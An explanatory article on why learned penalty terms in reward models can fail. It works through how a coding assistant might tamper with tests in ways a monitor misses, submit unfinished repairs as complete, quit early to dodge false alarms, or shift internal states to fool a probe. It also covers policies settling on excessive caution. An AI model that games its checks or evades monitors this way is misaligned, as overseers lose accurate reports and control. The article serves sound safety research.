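# Learned penalty terms in reward models, and whether a policy can evade them by leaving their scope

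## What a penalty term is, and what its scope is

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. To discourage a particular behaviour, designers often subtract an amount, called a penalty term, from the score whenever that behaviour appears. When the system is a language model (a model that generates text, including program code), the penalty usually comes from a second model that has learned from examples to recognise the unwanted behaviour. This second model is reliable only on some inputs, so the language model may shift towards behaviour that is just as unwanted but that the second model scores as harmless.

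Suppose a coding assistant is given a faulty program and a set of automatic tests, and earns reward when the tests pass. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *HACKTRACE* that the assistant can earn this reward by repairing the program or by removing the failing test. Its designers want only the repair, so they penalise test tampering, meaning any change to the tests that produces a pass without a repair to the program.

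### Policies, returns and reward models

The policy is the rule that turns a situation into behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the vocabulary with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is one point whenever the temperature lies within two degrees of the target. The policy gives a probability for each action in each state. Training begins with haphazard switching and works by trial and error towards a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole episode:

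G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Most of this is simpler for a language model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the next state as the current state with that token added. Rewards are typically zero until the response is complete, and developers commonly set γ to 1, so the return is a single number R(x, y), the reward for producing behaviour y in situation x.

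For code, the tests can supply that number. Nobody can write such a test for politeness or tact, and there developers use a reward model, a learned function that scores responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it, developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model r so that

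P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A lead of 2 points, for instance, corresponds to a preference about 88 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to score well on r.

This formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons don't determine where zero is. This doesn't matter for ranking responses, but a penalty needs a zero point, a score at which there is nothing to punish. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) give an example with five responses in which a cost model fitted to comparisons scores a safe response as unsafe because the responses it was compared with were even safer. They train their own cost model on absolute labels, harmful or harmless, instead. Penalties for coding assistants often come from a monitor, which is a classifier or language model that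 scores behaviour for an offence.

### The penalised objective

Training with a penalty term looks for the policy π that maximises

E[R(x, y) − λC(x, y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref).

Here E is the average over the situations that training presents and the responses that π gives to them. R is the reward, which the coding assistant gets for passing tests. C is the offence as the monitor detects it, say from 0 for no test tampering to 1 for a clear case. The weight λ sets how much reward a detected offence removes, so with λ = 4, a fully detected offence removes four points. The last term is the KL penalty, which compares π with the reference policy π_ref, the model before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models behave the same way and grows as π favours responses that π_ref would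 rarely give. The weight β sets how strongly this difference is penalised.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) is an early version for language models, with one learned model for reward, another for cost, and a λ that changes during training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the method as treating r − λc as a new reward function. Pandit and colleagues hold λ fixed and penalise only the amount by which the average cost exceeds a threshold. They prove that if the absolute value of the reward never exceeds R_max, a λ of at least R_max/ε keeps the average cost within ε of the threshold. The guarantee covers only the learned cost. Their cost model agrees with human safety judgements about 92 per cent of the time, so the theorem doesn't rule out harmful responses that the model scores as low-cost.

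The effect of the penalty on a single response is easy to isolate. Lambert derives the policy that maximises a reward minus a KL penalty, and with R − λC as the reward it is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp[(R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β].

Real training only approaches this optimum, but the formula shows that the penalty multiplies the weight of each response by exp(−λC/β). With λC = 2 and β = 0.5, that factor is about 1/55. With C = 0, it is exactly 1, both for an honest repair and for test tampering that the monitor scored as clean. Both also gain the same factor exp(R/β) from passing the tests.

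### Three limits of scope

The scope of a penalty term is the set of pairs (x, y), where x is a situation and y is a behaviour, for which the penalty is both applied and correct. The penalty is correct when C agrees with the score the designers would give after full inspection. A policy leaves the scope when it shifts to behaviour that is as unwanted as the penalised kind but receives no penalty, or too small a one.

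One limit on a penalty's scope is the gate, the rule that decides which inputs the penalty applies to during training. Suppose the designers run the monitor only on tasks where the assistant has permission to edit the test file. Shortcuts in tasks with read-only tests would then go unpenalised, even if the monitor could have recognised them. The test data of Jiang and colleagues contains such shortcuts. The gate looks sensible because, in the same data, 98.2 per cent of the shortcuts in tasks with editable tests involved a change to the tests.

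Even when the gate lets the penalty through, the learned score may be wrong. A monitor or reward model learns from examples that some earlier policy produced, and its accuracy on those examples is weak evidence about its accuracy elsewhere. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, but may diverge from it arbitrarily where the base policy seldom or never goes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that strong optimisation moves a policy into these thinly sampled regions. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the KL penalty counteracts this movement by keeping the model close to the training distribution. However, the KL penalty is indiscriminate, so it penalises improvements too.

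Accuracy also depends on what the labels mark. If the assistant deletes a failing test but another test still fails, the deletion counts as innocent under labels that mark only successful exploits. Jiang and colleagues trained two sets of monitors that differed only in whether the labels marked successful exploits or all attempts. They then measured how often each monitor ranked a shortcut attempt above an honest trajectory on the same problem, where 0.5 is chance. On tasks with editable tests, the monitors trained on successful exploits scored between 0.133 and 0.650, while those trained on attempts scored between 0.962 and 0.998.

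Monitors also make the opposite error of flagging honest repairs. Those pairs are outside the scope too, because the penalty is incorrect there, but a policy that moves to them does not evade the penalty.

However good the monitor is, training can penalise only what the policy does during training. Jiang and colleagues use programming-contest problems with at most three turns of revision. An assistant trained that way might later work for hours inside a company's codebase, where it could make a check pass in ways that no contest problem allowed. Even if the monitor could have recognised those methods, training would not have penalised them, because no score for them entered an update. The same holds for any behaviour the policy never tried during training.

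### Leaving the scope, paying and tampering

Reward hacking is getting a high reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to encourage. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) first defined it formally, as a case where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper also shows that few proxies are immune. In a traffic simulation described in *Correlated Proxies*, autonomous vehicles rewarded for average speed block the on-ramps, so the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramps stand still.

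Test tampering is reward hacking against R, and leaving the penalty's scope is reward hacking against R − λC, the reward meant to fix the problem. Yang and colleagues make the general point that every term added to a reward to guide learning, a practice called reward shaping, gives the policy something new to exploit. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling the distinct mechanisms called "reward hacking" into one rate, and this warning applies to penalties too.

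A policy can commit an offence openly and accept the penalty when the reward for the offence is larger. Random errors by the monitor belong in the same category, because they only shrink the effective penalty. If a monitor is wrong at random one time in ten, the average penalty is 0.9λ for an offence and 0.1λ for honest work, so it deters the offence as much as a perfect monitor with a penalty of 0.8λ. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) simulated such a monitor in a coding environment by flipping a tenth of the correct labels at random. It estimated an expected reward of 0.8 for reward hacking and about 1.25 for attempting to solve the problem, so hacking was not worthwhile. Only systematic error, meaning error on a recognisable kind of behaviour, creates a particular kind of test tampering for the policy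 to move to.

Interference with the penalty's machinery is different again. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study inappropriate influence on the reward process itself and expressly set aside the mere gaming of a reward function. They separate tampering with the reward function, which includes its source code and the feedback that trains it, from tampering with the information that reaches it. The coding assistant would tamper with its penalty by editing the monitor's code, say, or by falsifying the log that the monitor receives. (Test tampering interferes with the machinery of R. It is the offence that the penalty targets, and it leaves the penalty's own machinery alone.)

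Some cases are hard to place in these categories. Suppose a pass earns 3 points, an honest attempt earns 1 on average, and λ is 4. Test tampering that the monitor scores correctly, at C = 1, nets 3 − 4 = −1. If the monitor scores one variety of tampering at only 0.25, that variety nets 3 − 1 = 2, which is more than an honest attempt earns. The policy still incurs some penalty, but it has left the scope because the error is in C. If C were 1 and λ only 1.5, tampering would net 1.5, and the policy would be accepting the penalty rather than leaving its scope. A small increase in λ would fix this second problem. Raising λ to 12 would fix the first by bringing the under-scored variety down to 0, but it would also triple the penalty for every false alarm. If C is 0, no λ is large enough.

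Suppose the monitor scores a response too low because of how the policy presents its work. Although the policy has influenced the monitor's input, this is better described as leaving the penalty's scope than as tampering, as long as the monitor received the whole response unaltered. It would be tampering if the record given to the monitor no longer contained what the policy did.

Monitors that take the policy's internal states as input are harder to fit into the definition of scope. Wong and colleagues trained a language model against a probe, a small classifier that works on those states, and found that training shifted the states in a way that lowered the probe's scores. The visible response need not change, so the probe can become less accurate on the same text even though nobody has falsified a log. The definition can cover this case if "behaviour" includes the internal states that accompany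 a response, but then one can no longer tell from the text alone whether a response is in scope.

### Leaving without intending to

None of this requires the policy to represent the penalty or plan around it. The usual algorithms sample responses, score them, and raise the probability of the tokens in those that scored well. In the experiments of Wong and colleagues, each training step samples sixteen responses to each of sixteen prompts. If fifteen attempts at one bug fail or incur the penalty, and the other tampers with the tests in a way that the monitor happens to score as clean, that response gets the highest score, so the update makes it and similar responses more probable. The calculation doesn't include the reason for the high score. Everitt and colleagues similarly allow that reward tampering may or may not need advanced causal reasoning, and cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's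 idea that competence often precedes comprehension.

A policy has to leave the penalty's scope by chance before training can reinforce doing so, and the KL penalty and the reward for honest work both discourage it. *EvalSafetyGap* reports one suggestive comparison, in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6 per cent and R1-Zero, a variant tuned by reinforcement learning, at 13.9 per cent. The comparison covers one model family under one protocol, and it concerns reward hacking in general. It does not show whether, or how often, training pushes a policy out of the scope of a penalty that was added to stop such hacking.

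A second question is whether good behaviour learned inside a penalty's scope carries over outside it. An assistant that stops tampering with tests wherever the penalty applies may have learned to leave tests alone everywhere, or only where tampering is penalised. If the two policies differ only in situations that never arose in training, the penalised objective gives them exactly the same value. Only observing the assistant outside the scope can show which policy it learned.

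## When it pays a policy to leave the penalised region

A penalty lowers the return from an offence wherever the penalty applies. The behaviour that training then favours depends on the alternatives, and a model with three options is enough to work out when leaving the penalty's scope is the best choice.

### Paying, complying or leaving

Suppose a coding assistant works through a long series of tasks. At each step it can make an honest repair, for a reward of 1. It can also tamper with the tests in a way that the monitor recognises, which is inside the penalty's scope and earns 3 minus the penalty λ, or in a way that the monitor scores as clean, which is outside the scope and earns 2.5. Switching to out-of-scope tampering subtracts a one-off amount k from the total reward, which represents whatever the switch requires, such as unrewarded effort. Without a penalty, the assistant has no reason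 to switch, because in-scope tampering earns more and has no such deduction.

This example uses a discount factor γ of 0.9, which Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, interprets as a 10 per cent chance of not reaching the next step. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth 1/(1 − γ) = 10 in total, so complying returns 10, offending inside the penalty's scope returns 10(3 − λ), and offending outside it returns 25 − k.

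| Option | k = 10, λ = 1 | k = 10, λ = 3 | k = 20, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| Offend inside the scope | **20** | 0 | 0 |
| Offend outside the scope | 15 | **15** | 5 |

With a penalty of 1, the best policy tampers openly and incurs the penalty. A penalty of 3 removes the benefit of tampering openly, but the assistant does better by leaving the penalty's scope than by repairing programs honestly. With the same penalty, the assistant complies only when leaving the scope reduces its reward by 20.

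Leaving beats complying when

(2.5 − 1)/(1 − γ) > k,

which here means k < 15. It beats paying when

λ > (3 − 2.5) + (1 − γ)k.

At k = 10, this last threshold is 1.5. The best policy incurs the penalty when λ is below 1.5 and leaves the penalised region when λ is above 1.5, and no value of λ makes compliance the best option. At k = 20, the best policy incurs the penalty when λ is below 2 and complies when λ is above 2.

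λ is absent from the comparison between leaving and complying. Once it is large enough to deter the covered offence, the remaining choice is between 25 − k and 10, and a designer who raises λ from 3 to 300 changes neither number.

Task length changes the incentive to leave. With γ = 0.99, leaving yields more than complying for any k below 150, and with γ = 0.5 only for k below 3. Without discounting, leaving gains 1.5T over T steps, so a cost of k = 20 keeps the assistant compliant for 13 steps but not 14. A penalty that works on short tasks, such as the contest problems of Jiang and colleagues, might therefore fail on long ones even if the monitor is equally accurate on both.

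### When honest work also draws the penalty

So far the monitor has never flagged an honest repair. Suppose it does so at a rate f. Complying then earns 1 − λf per step, and leaving beats it when

(1.5 + λf)/(1 − γ) > k.

λ is back in the comparison, and it now favours leaving. Take k = 20, the case in which a penalty of 3 worked, and let the monitor flag one honest repair in ten. The best policy pays when λ is below about 2.2, complies between 2.2 and 5, and leaves above 5. A designer who doubled λ from 3 to 6 to be on the safe side would make evasion the best policy. If the monitor flags one honest repair in five, the range in which compliance is best disappears altogether: the best policy pays below 2.5 and leaves above it.

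This calculation assumes that the monitor never flags the uncovered offence by mistake. If the monitor's errors are random, it will flag that offence about as often as it flags honest repairs, since it scores both as clean before the error. The two expected penalties then cancel, and λ drops out again. The penalty affects the comparison only through the difference between the two rates. A gate creates such a difference even when the errors are random, because there are no false alarms on inputs where it switches the penalty off. A policy that can influence which inputs it faces then has an incentive to steer towards those inputs, even if it would gain nothing from offending.

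### The optimum for a language model

A language model that receives one score per response has no later steps over which to recover a one-off cost. In its case the KL penalty on rare responses does the work of k. Written out in full, Lambert's optimum for the penalised reward is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp[(R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β] / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Write r for R − λC and take the logarithm of both sides, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective turns it into

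E[r] − β·KL(π, π_ref) = β log Z − β·KL(π, π*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximiser. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier, and describes the result as the base policy exponentially tilted towards reward.

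The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution in statistical physics and to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007, and notes that the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove the version with a learned cost in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a version with several learned safety scores, each with its own weight, in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*.

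Now suppose that the responses to some prompt fall into three groups. The reference policy gives a good response with probability 0.9, an offence that the monitor flags with probability 0.099, and an offence that the monitor misses with probability 0.001. Good responses earn 1 and both offences earn 3, but the flagged offence incurs a penalty of 5, which leaves it at −2. The formula gives these shares of responses:

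| β | Good | Flagged offence | Unflagged offence | Unflagged offence with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 94.3% | 0.03% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.25 | 23.2% | below 0.001% | 76.8% | 1.0% |

The penalty does reduce offending overall. At β = 0.25 and with no penalty, 99.7 per cent of responses would be offences of one kind or the other. But the probability that the penalty takes from the flagged offence goes to the two remaining groups in a fixed proportion,

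unflagged/good = (0.001/0.9) · exp[(3 − 1)/β],

and λ does not appear in it. At β = 1 there is one unflagged offence for every 122 good responses, and at β = 0.25 there are more than three for every good one. An infinite λ would raise the unflagged share at β = 1 from 0.810 to 0.814 per cent, and would have no visible effect at the other two values.

The unflagged offence overtakes the good response when the extra reward, here 2, exceeds β times the logarithm of 0.9/0.001, which is about 6.8β. So β log(π_ref(good)/π_ref(unflagged)) takes the place of k, and the switch happens at β ≈ 0.29. Unlike in the three-option model, the policy's probabilities change smoothly at the threshold. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar contrast in a mathematical model of training on error-prone reward checks. Without a KL penalty, the total probability of bad answers goes to 0 or 1, while any β above zero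 makes it settle in between. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves a related result as a safeguard against policies that collapse onto a few outputs. If the reference policy gives every option some probability, the optimal policy does too, so no finite penalty λ removes even the flagged offence entirely.

Values of β used in practice are hard to apply to this example, because β only has meaning relative to the scale of the rewards. *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes 0.04 as a substantially larger KL coefficient than the one it otherwise uses for training on mathematics. This setting delayed the collapse of training but gave clearly lower accuracy, because it held the policy too close to the base model. If the formula applied directly, a β of 0.04 would subtract 0.27 points for the 900-to-1 rarity of the unflagged offence, far less than the 2 points that offence gains. The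 comparison is loose, since the algorithm in those experiments, GRPO, scores each response relative to others for the same prompt and so rescales the rewards.

### What the monitor's own figures would show

A developer watching the flagged rate in this example would conclude that the penalty had worked. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average measured cost never rises as λ grows, and use this to choose λ. The designer sets a budget for the average cost, and a binary search over a small set of prompts finds the λ that meets it. Chittepu and colleagues call this λ a shadow price for harmfulness, meaning the amount of reward worth giving up to reduce the average cost by one unit.

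With β = 0.25 and a budget of 1 flagged response in 100, the search would return a λ of about 2.2. The policy would meet the budget exactly, but 76 per cent of its responses would be offences that the monitor misses. Like the guarantee of Pandit and colleagues, the theorem covers only measured cost. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the calibration may be sensitive to a mismatch between calibration and deployment prompts. Here the mismatch is between what the monitor flags and what counts as an offence, so it would remain even if the prompts were the same.

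A policy gets near this optimum only if it produces the unflagged offence during training. At a probability of 0.001, the offence would appear about once every four training steps with the 256 responses per step that Wong and colleagues used. An offence with a reference probability of one in a billion would probably never appear in a training run of ordinary length, however much reward it would earn.

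### False alarms within a single prompt

False alarms have the same effect here as in the three-option model, but its size also depends on how they are distributed across the good responses. Suppose the monitor gives every good response a score of 0.1 instead of 0. At β = 0.5 and λ = 5, this raises the unflagged share from 5.7 to 14 per cent, and doubling λ to 10 raises it to 31 per cent. If the monitor instead gives a score of 1 to one recognisable tenth of the good responses and 0 to the rest, the policy stops producing that tenth. The unflagged share then rises only to 6.3 per cent, and increasing λ hardly changes it. A small false alarm on every good response therefore pushes the policy out of the penalised region more than a large one on a tenth of them, although the average score on good responses is 0.1 in both cases.

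Only score differences between responses to the same prompt affect the policy. If a prompt makes every response look suspicious, so that the monitor adds the same amount to all the scores, that amount cancels when Z(x) normalises the probabilities. Huang and colleagues use this invariance by stating their safety constraints as improvements over the reference policy, so shifts that depend only on the prompt have no effect. Comparison data leave the zero point undetermined, but with a fixed λ it does not affect which responses the policy prefers.

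### Ending the episode to stop the penalties

A constant penalty cancels only when every prompt receives exactly one score. If the monitor scores each step and the policy controls how many steps there are, the penalty no longer cancels, because the policy can avoid further penalties by stopping.

Suppose finishing a repair earns the assistant 3 points, and it loses 0.5 points on average to false alarms with each further revision. If the repair needs five more revisions, continuing is worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If it needs eight, continuing is worth −1, so giving up, which is worth 0, is the better policy. Giving up openly doesn't leave the scope in the sense used so far, because an admitted failure is less unwanted than test tampering. Submitting an unfinished repair as complete may well be as unwanted as tampering, and it isn't penalised if the monitor checks only for changes to the tests.

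Gao works through a small example in which the numbers are exact. A robot moves on a grid of three rows and four columns with one wall, and the episode ends when it reaches either of two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips to one side or the other. The reward for every other square determines the best route:

- At −0.04 per step, the robot takes a long way round to avoid slipping into the bad exit.
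- Between −0.4278 and −0.0850, it takes the shortest route to the good exit and accepts that risk.
- Below −1.6284, it generally heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the one worth −1.
- Above zero, it avoids both exits and never leaves.

The bad exit carries the same loss of 1 in each of these cases, but the penalty per step is now so large that the longer walk to the good exit would leave the robot with a lower total reward. Gao does not model a monitor, but one that raises false alarms on a fraction f of steps, with a penalty λ for each, would have the same effect, subtracting an average of λf per step. If f is one in ten, the robot would start heading for the nearest exit when λ reaches about 16.

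*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem in adversarial imitation learning, where the per-step reward comes from a learned model. A classifier called a discriminator learns to tell an expert's steps from the policy's, and the policy earns reward for steps that pass as the expert's. One common formula for converting the discriminator's output into a reward always gives negative values, and another always gives positive ones. A third can give either, but its rewards tend to be negative early in training, because an untrained policy is easy to tell from an expert. The software assigns zero reward, often implicitly, to everything after the episode ends. When the rewards are negative, ending the episode early gives a higher total, so agents commonly do that instead of learning to imitate the expert. The always-positive formula instead gives the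 agent a reason to prolong the episode by moving in loops near the expert's path without finishing the task.

This bias can also be mistaken for competence. Kostrikov and colleagues found that an always-negative reward can do well in some tasks without any expert demonstrations, because those tasks happen to require finishing quickly. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such algorithms, distinguishes the bias from competence with a pair of three-state environments. In both, the agent can either alternate between two states until time runs out or step into a third that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards stopping does well in the negative version and badly in the positive one.

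The remedy in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* is to learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of letting that reward default to zero. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this fails when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. If most of the expected reward comes from ending the episode, the agent may not distinguish the expert's ending from the others. The coding assistant is in this position, since it can end a task by repairing the program, giving up, or submitting something unfinished.

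For a chat model, the nearest equivalent is a short or evasive reply, because the monitor could penalise each additional sentence. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists excessive caution among the patterns that policies adopt to score well on a reward model. This fits the incentive to avoid penalties, but it could equally come from annotators who preferred cautious answers.

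### Hide-and-seek and the edge of the play area

A simulated game of hide-and-seek provides a well-known example of agents leaving the region their designers had in mind. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step after a preparation phase, hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. This reward didn't require them to stay in the arena. Some hiders ran away from the environment behind boxes, which the paper lists as one way agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment's design. In several variants with one hider and no walls, the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields, and the main game's more elaborate strategies never developed.

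The evidence supports the claim that some hiders fled and that the designers penalised leaving, but it includes no measured rate of fleeing before and after the penalty. In the familiar version of the story, the hiders ran away endlessly until the designers penalised it. The word "endlessly" comes from Packt Hub, a technology news site that summarised OpenAI's findings and said this happened in rare cases when there was no explicit negative reward for leaving the play area. The paper reports the penalty as part of the standard set-up, in which agents received −10 for going too far outside a square of 18 metres. OpenAI's post on the work says the purpose was to confine the agents to a reasonable space.

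The exit condition indicates how large such a penalty has to be. A hider earns 2 points more per step when hidden than when seen. If the penalty of 10 applies on every step outside, fleeing earns at most 1 − 10 = −9 per step, which is worse than being seen inside, so a hider never gains by fleeing. If the penalty applies only once, a hider that would otherwise be seen could recover it in five steps. Since 144 of an episode's 240 steps carry reward, fleeing would then be worthwhile for any hider likely to be seen often inside.

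The hiders had found a place where the reward still applied but no longer measured what the designers intended. They were not evading a learned penalty, and the remedy was to penalise agents for being there. This was easy because the simulator knows every agent's position exactly, so C always correctly identified which agents had left. A coding assistant has no such coordinates, and a penalty for leaving its monitor's scope would need a second monitor that recognises what the first one misses. Even in the simulator, the penalty covered only the agents' positions, because that was all the designers had specified. Packt Hub also reports that hiders removed ramps from the play area, and in a simpler version of the game Baker and colleagues gave a negative reward for taking objects outside too.

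In another experiment, Baker and colleagues did compare training with and without a boundary penalty. The hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers hoped they would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still immobile, and trapped them there with boxes. In the standard version, hiders lost a point for being too close to a wall after the preparation phase, and the strategy took about 70 billion samples to emerge. Without the penalty, it took about half as many. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers towards the corner with a long box, which took about twice as many samples as the standard version. The seekers ended up in the corner in all three versions.

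## Shaping terms that cannot be exploited, and why a safety penalty is not one of them

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. They report, in a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap, the agent received the reward while riding towards the goal and no penalty while riding away.

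Klassen reduces the problem to a short road on which every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. A bonus of 3 for each forward move makes that move gain 2 points, while a backward move still loses 1. Going back and forth once therefore gains a point, and the agent can repeat this without limit, but it can earn the goal reward only once. If each backward move loses 3 more points, a forward move still gains 2 but a backward move loses 4. Going back and forth then loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus was added, so the agent no longer gains by repeating it.

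### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, and adds the following shaping reward to every move from a state s to a state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On Klassen's road, γ is 1 and the successive positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. By the theorem, adding F to any reward function leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment and for every choice of Φ, even a bad one.

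The proof adds up the shaping rewards over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. With discounting, the successive moves contribute:

- first move: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second move: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third move: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)
- last move: γ^N·Φ(s_N) − γ^(N−1)·Φ(s_(N−1))

The positive term in each line cancels the negative term in the next. Only two terms survive:

total shaping = γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

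The first term shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen notes that this holds for all policies, not just the best one, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

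*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares the potential to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route. A walker who returns to the starting point has gained no height, however many hills were on the way. The bicycle's original bonus rewarded movement toward the goal but did not penalize movement away from it, so riding in a loop could earn a net reward.

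Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that any other added term can produce a suboptimal policy unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment. Jenner and colleagues show that if a bounded term is not a potential difference, there must be two endless paths from the same state that collect different totals of it. Suppose the totals differ by 4, the agent can choose between the two paths, and the original reward favours the path with the smaller total by 2. Adding the term then makes the path that is worse under the original reward score higher by 2.

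Potential differences are the only additions that are safe in every environment, and Jenner and colleagues prove that this remains true even for a much smaller set of possible environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies in one given environment, and these include more than potential shaping. For instance, if a move already leads nowhere useful, an extra penalty on it does not change which policies are optimal. A designer needs to know the environment to rely on this, but not to use potential shaping.

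### When the episode ends

Most training episodes end, so the term γ^N·Φ(s_N) doesn't vanish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this breaks the guarantee, because the policy's actions influence where the episode stops.

In his example, an agent in a state with potential 0 can move to either of two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second. With shaping, however, moving to the first is worth 1000γ and moving to the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the first is worth more whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.101. At γ = 0.9, the first is worth 900 and the second 109.

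The potential of the final state must be zero, so that the last move cancels whatever potential the agent has built up. In the example, this restores the original choice between 0 and 100. Setting the shaping reward for the final move to zero, as Grześ had earlier suggested, doesn't help, because a designer could have assigned the same lopsided potentials to the states just before the exits. The final state's potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts an episode short, although the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Without discounting, it is enough for all final states to share the same potential, so the 9 that Klassen assigns to the goal is harmless.

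The final move also explains why a constant penalty per step can drive a policy to the nearest exit, as happened to the robot on the grid. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount c to every reward does not change which policy is optimal. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is potential shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). They add that the same shift can change the optimal policy if the agent can reach a final state.

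Suppose the coding assistant loses 0.5 points to false alarms at each revision and γ is 0.9. A constant potential of −0.5/(−0.1) = 5 gives the same penalty per revision. To leave the assistant's choices unchanged, the final move would also have to carry a 5-point penalty, equal to the discounted total of losing 0.5 points at every step forever. Ordinary monitors don't apply this final penalty, so the assistant loses fewer points if it gives up early.

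### Why a deterrent must give up the guarantee

Suppose a designer builds a safety penalty from potentials to get the guarantee. The state in which the assistant has tampered with the tests gets a potential of −20, and every other state gets 0. With γ = 0.9, tampering immediately lowers the reward by 0.9 × 20 = 18 points, which looks like a serious deterrent.

But the assistant then receives 20 − 18 = 2 points for every further step it spends in the tampered state. Discounted to the moment of tampering, an endless series of these rewards is worth 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18 points. If the assistant restores the tests on the next step, or the episode ends there, it receives 20 points one step later, which are also worth 18. The discounted later rewards always cancel the penalty in full. If tampering is the last move of the episode, there is no penalty, because the final state has a potential of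 zero.

A penalty can deter behaviour that the original reward makes optimal only by changing which policies are optimal. Potential shaping provably never does that, however large the potential. If every optimal policy under the original reward involves tampering, every optimal policy under the shaped reward does too. The same is true of the wider class of harmless changes that Skalse and colleagues describe, because they also preserve the optimal policies.

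If the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the designer can assign −20 to tampering itself. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) explains that earlier researchers extended the method in this way. But to recover the original optimal policy, the agent has to add the potential back to its estimate of each action's value before choosing, which removes the −20. Without this correction, the potential can deter tampering, but the optimal policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

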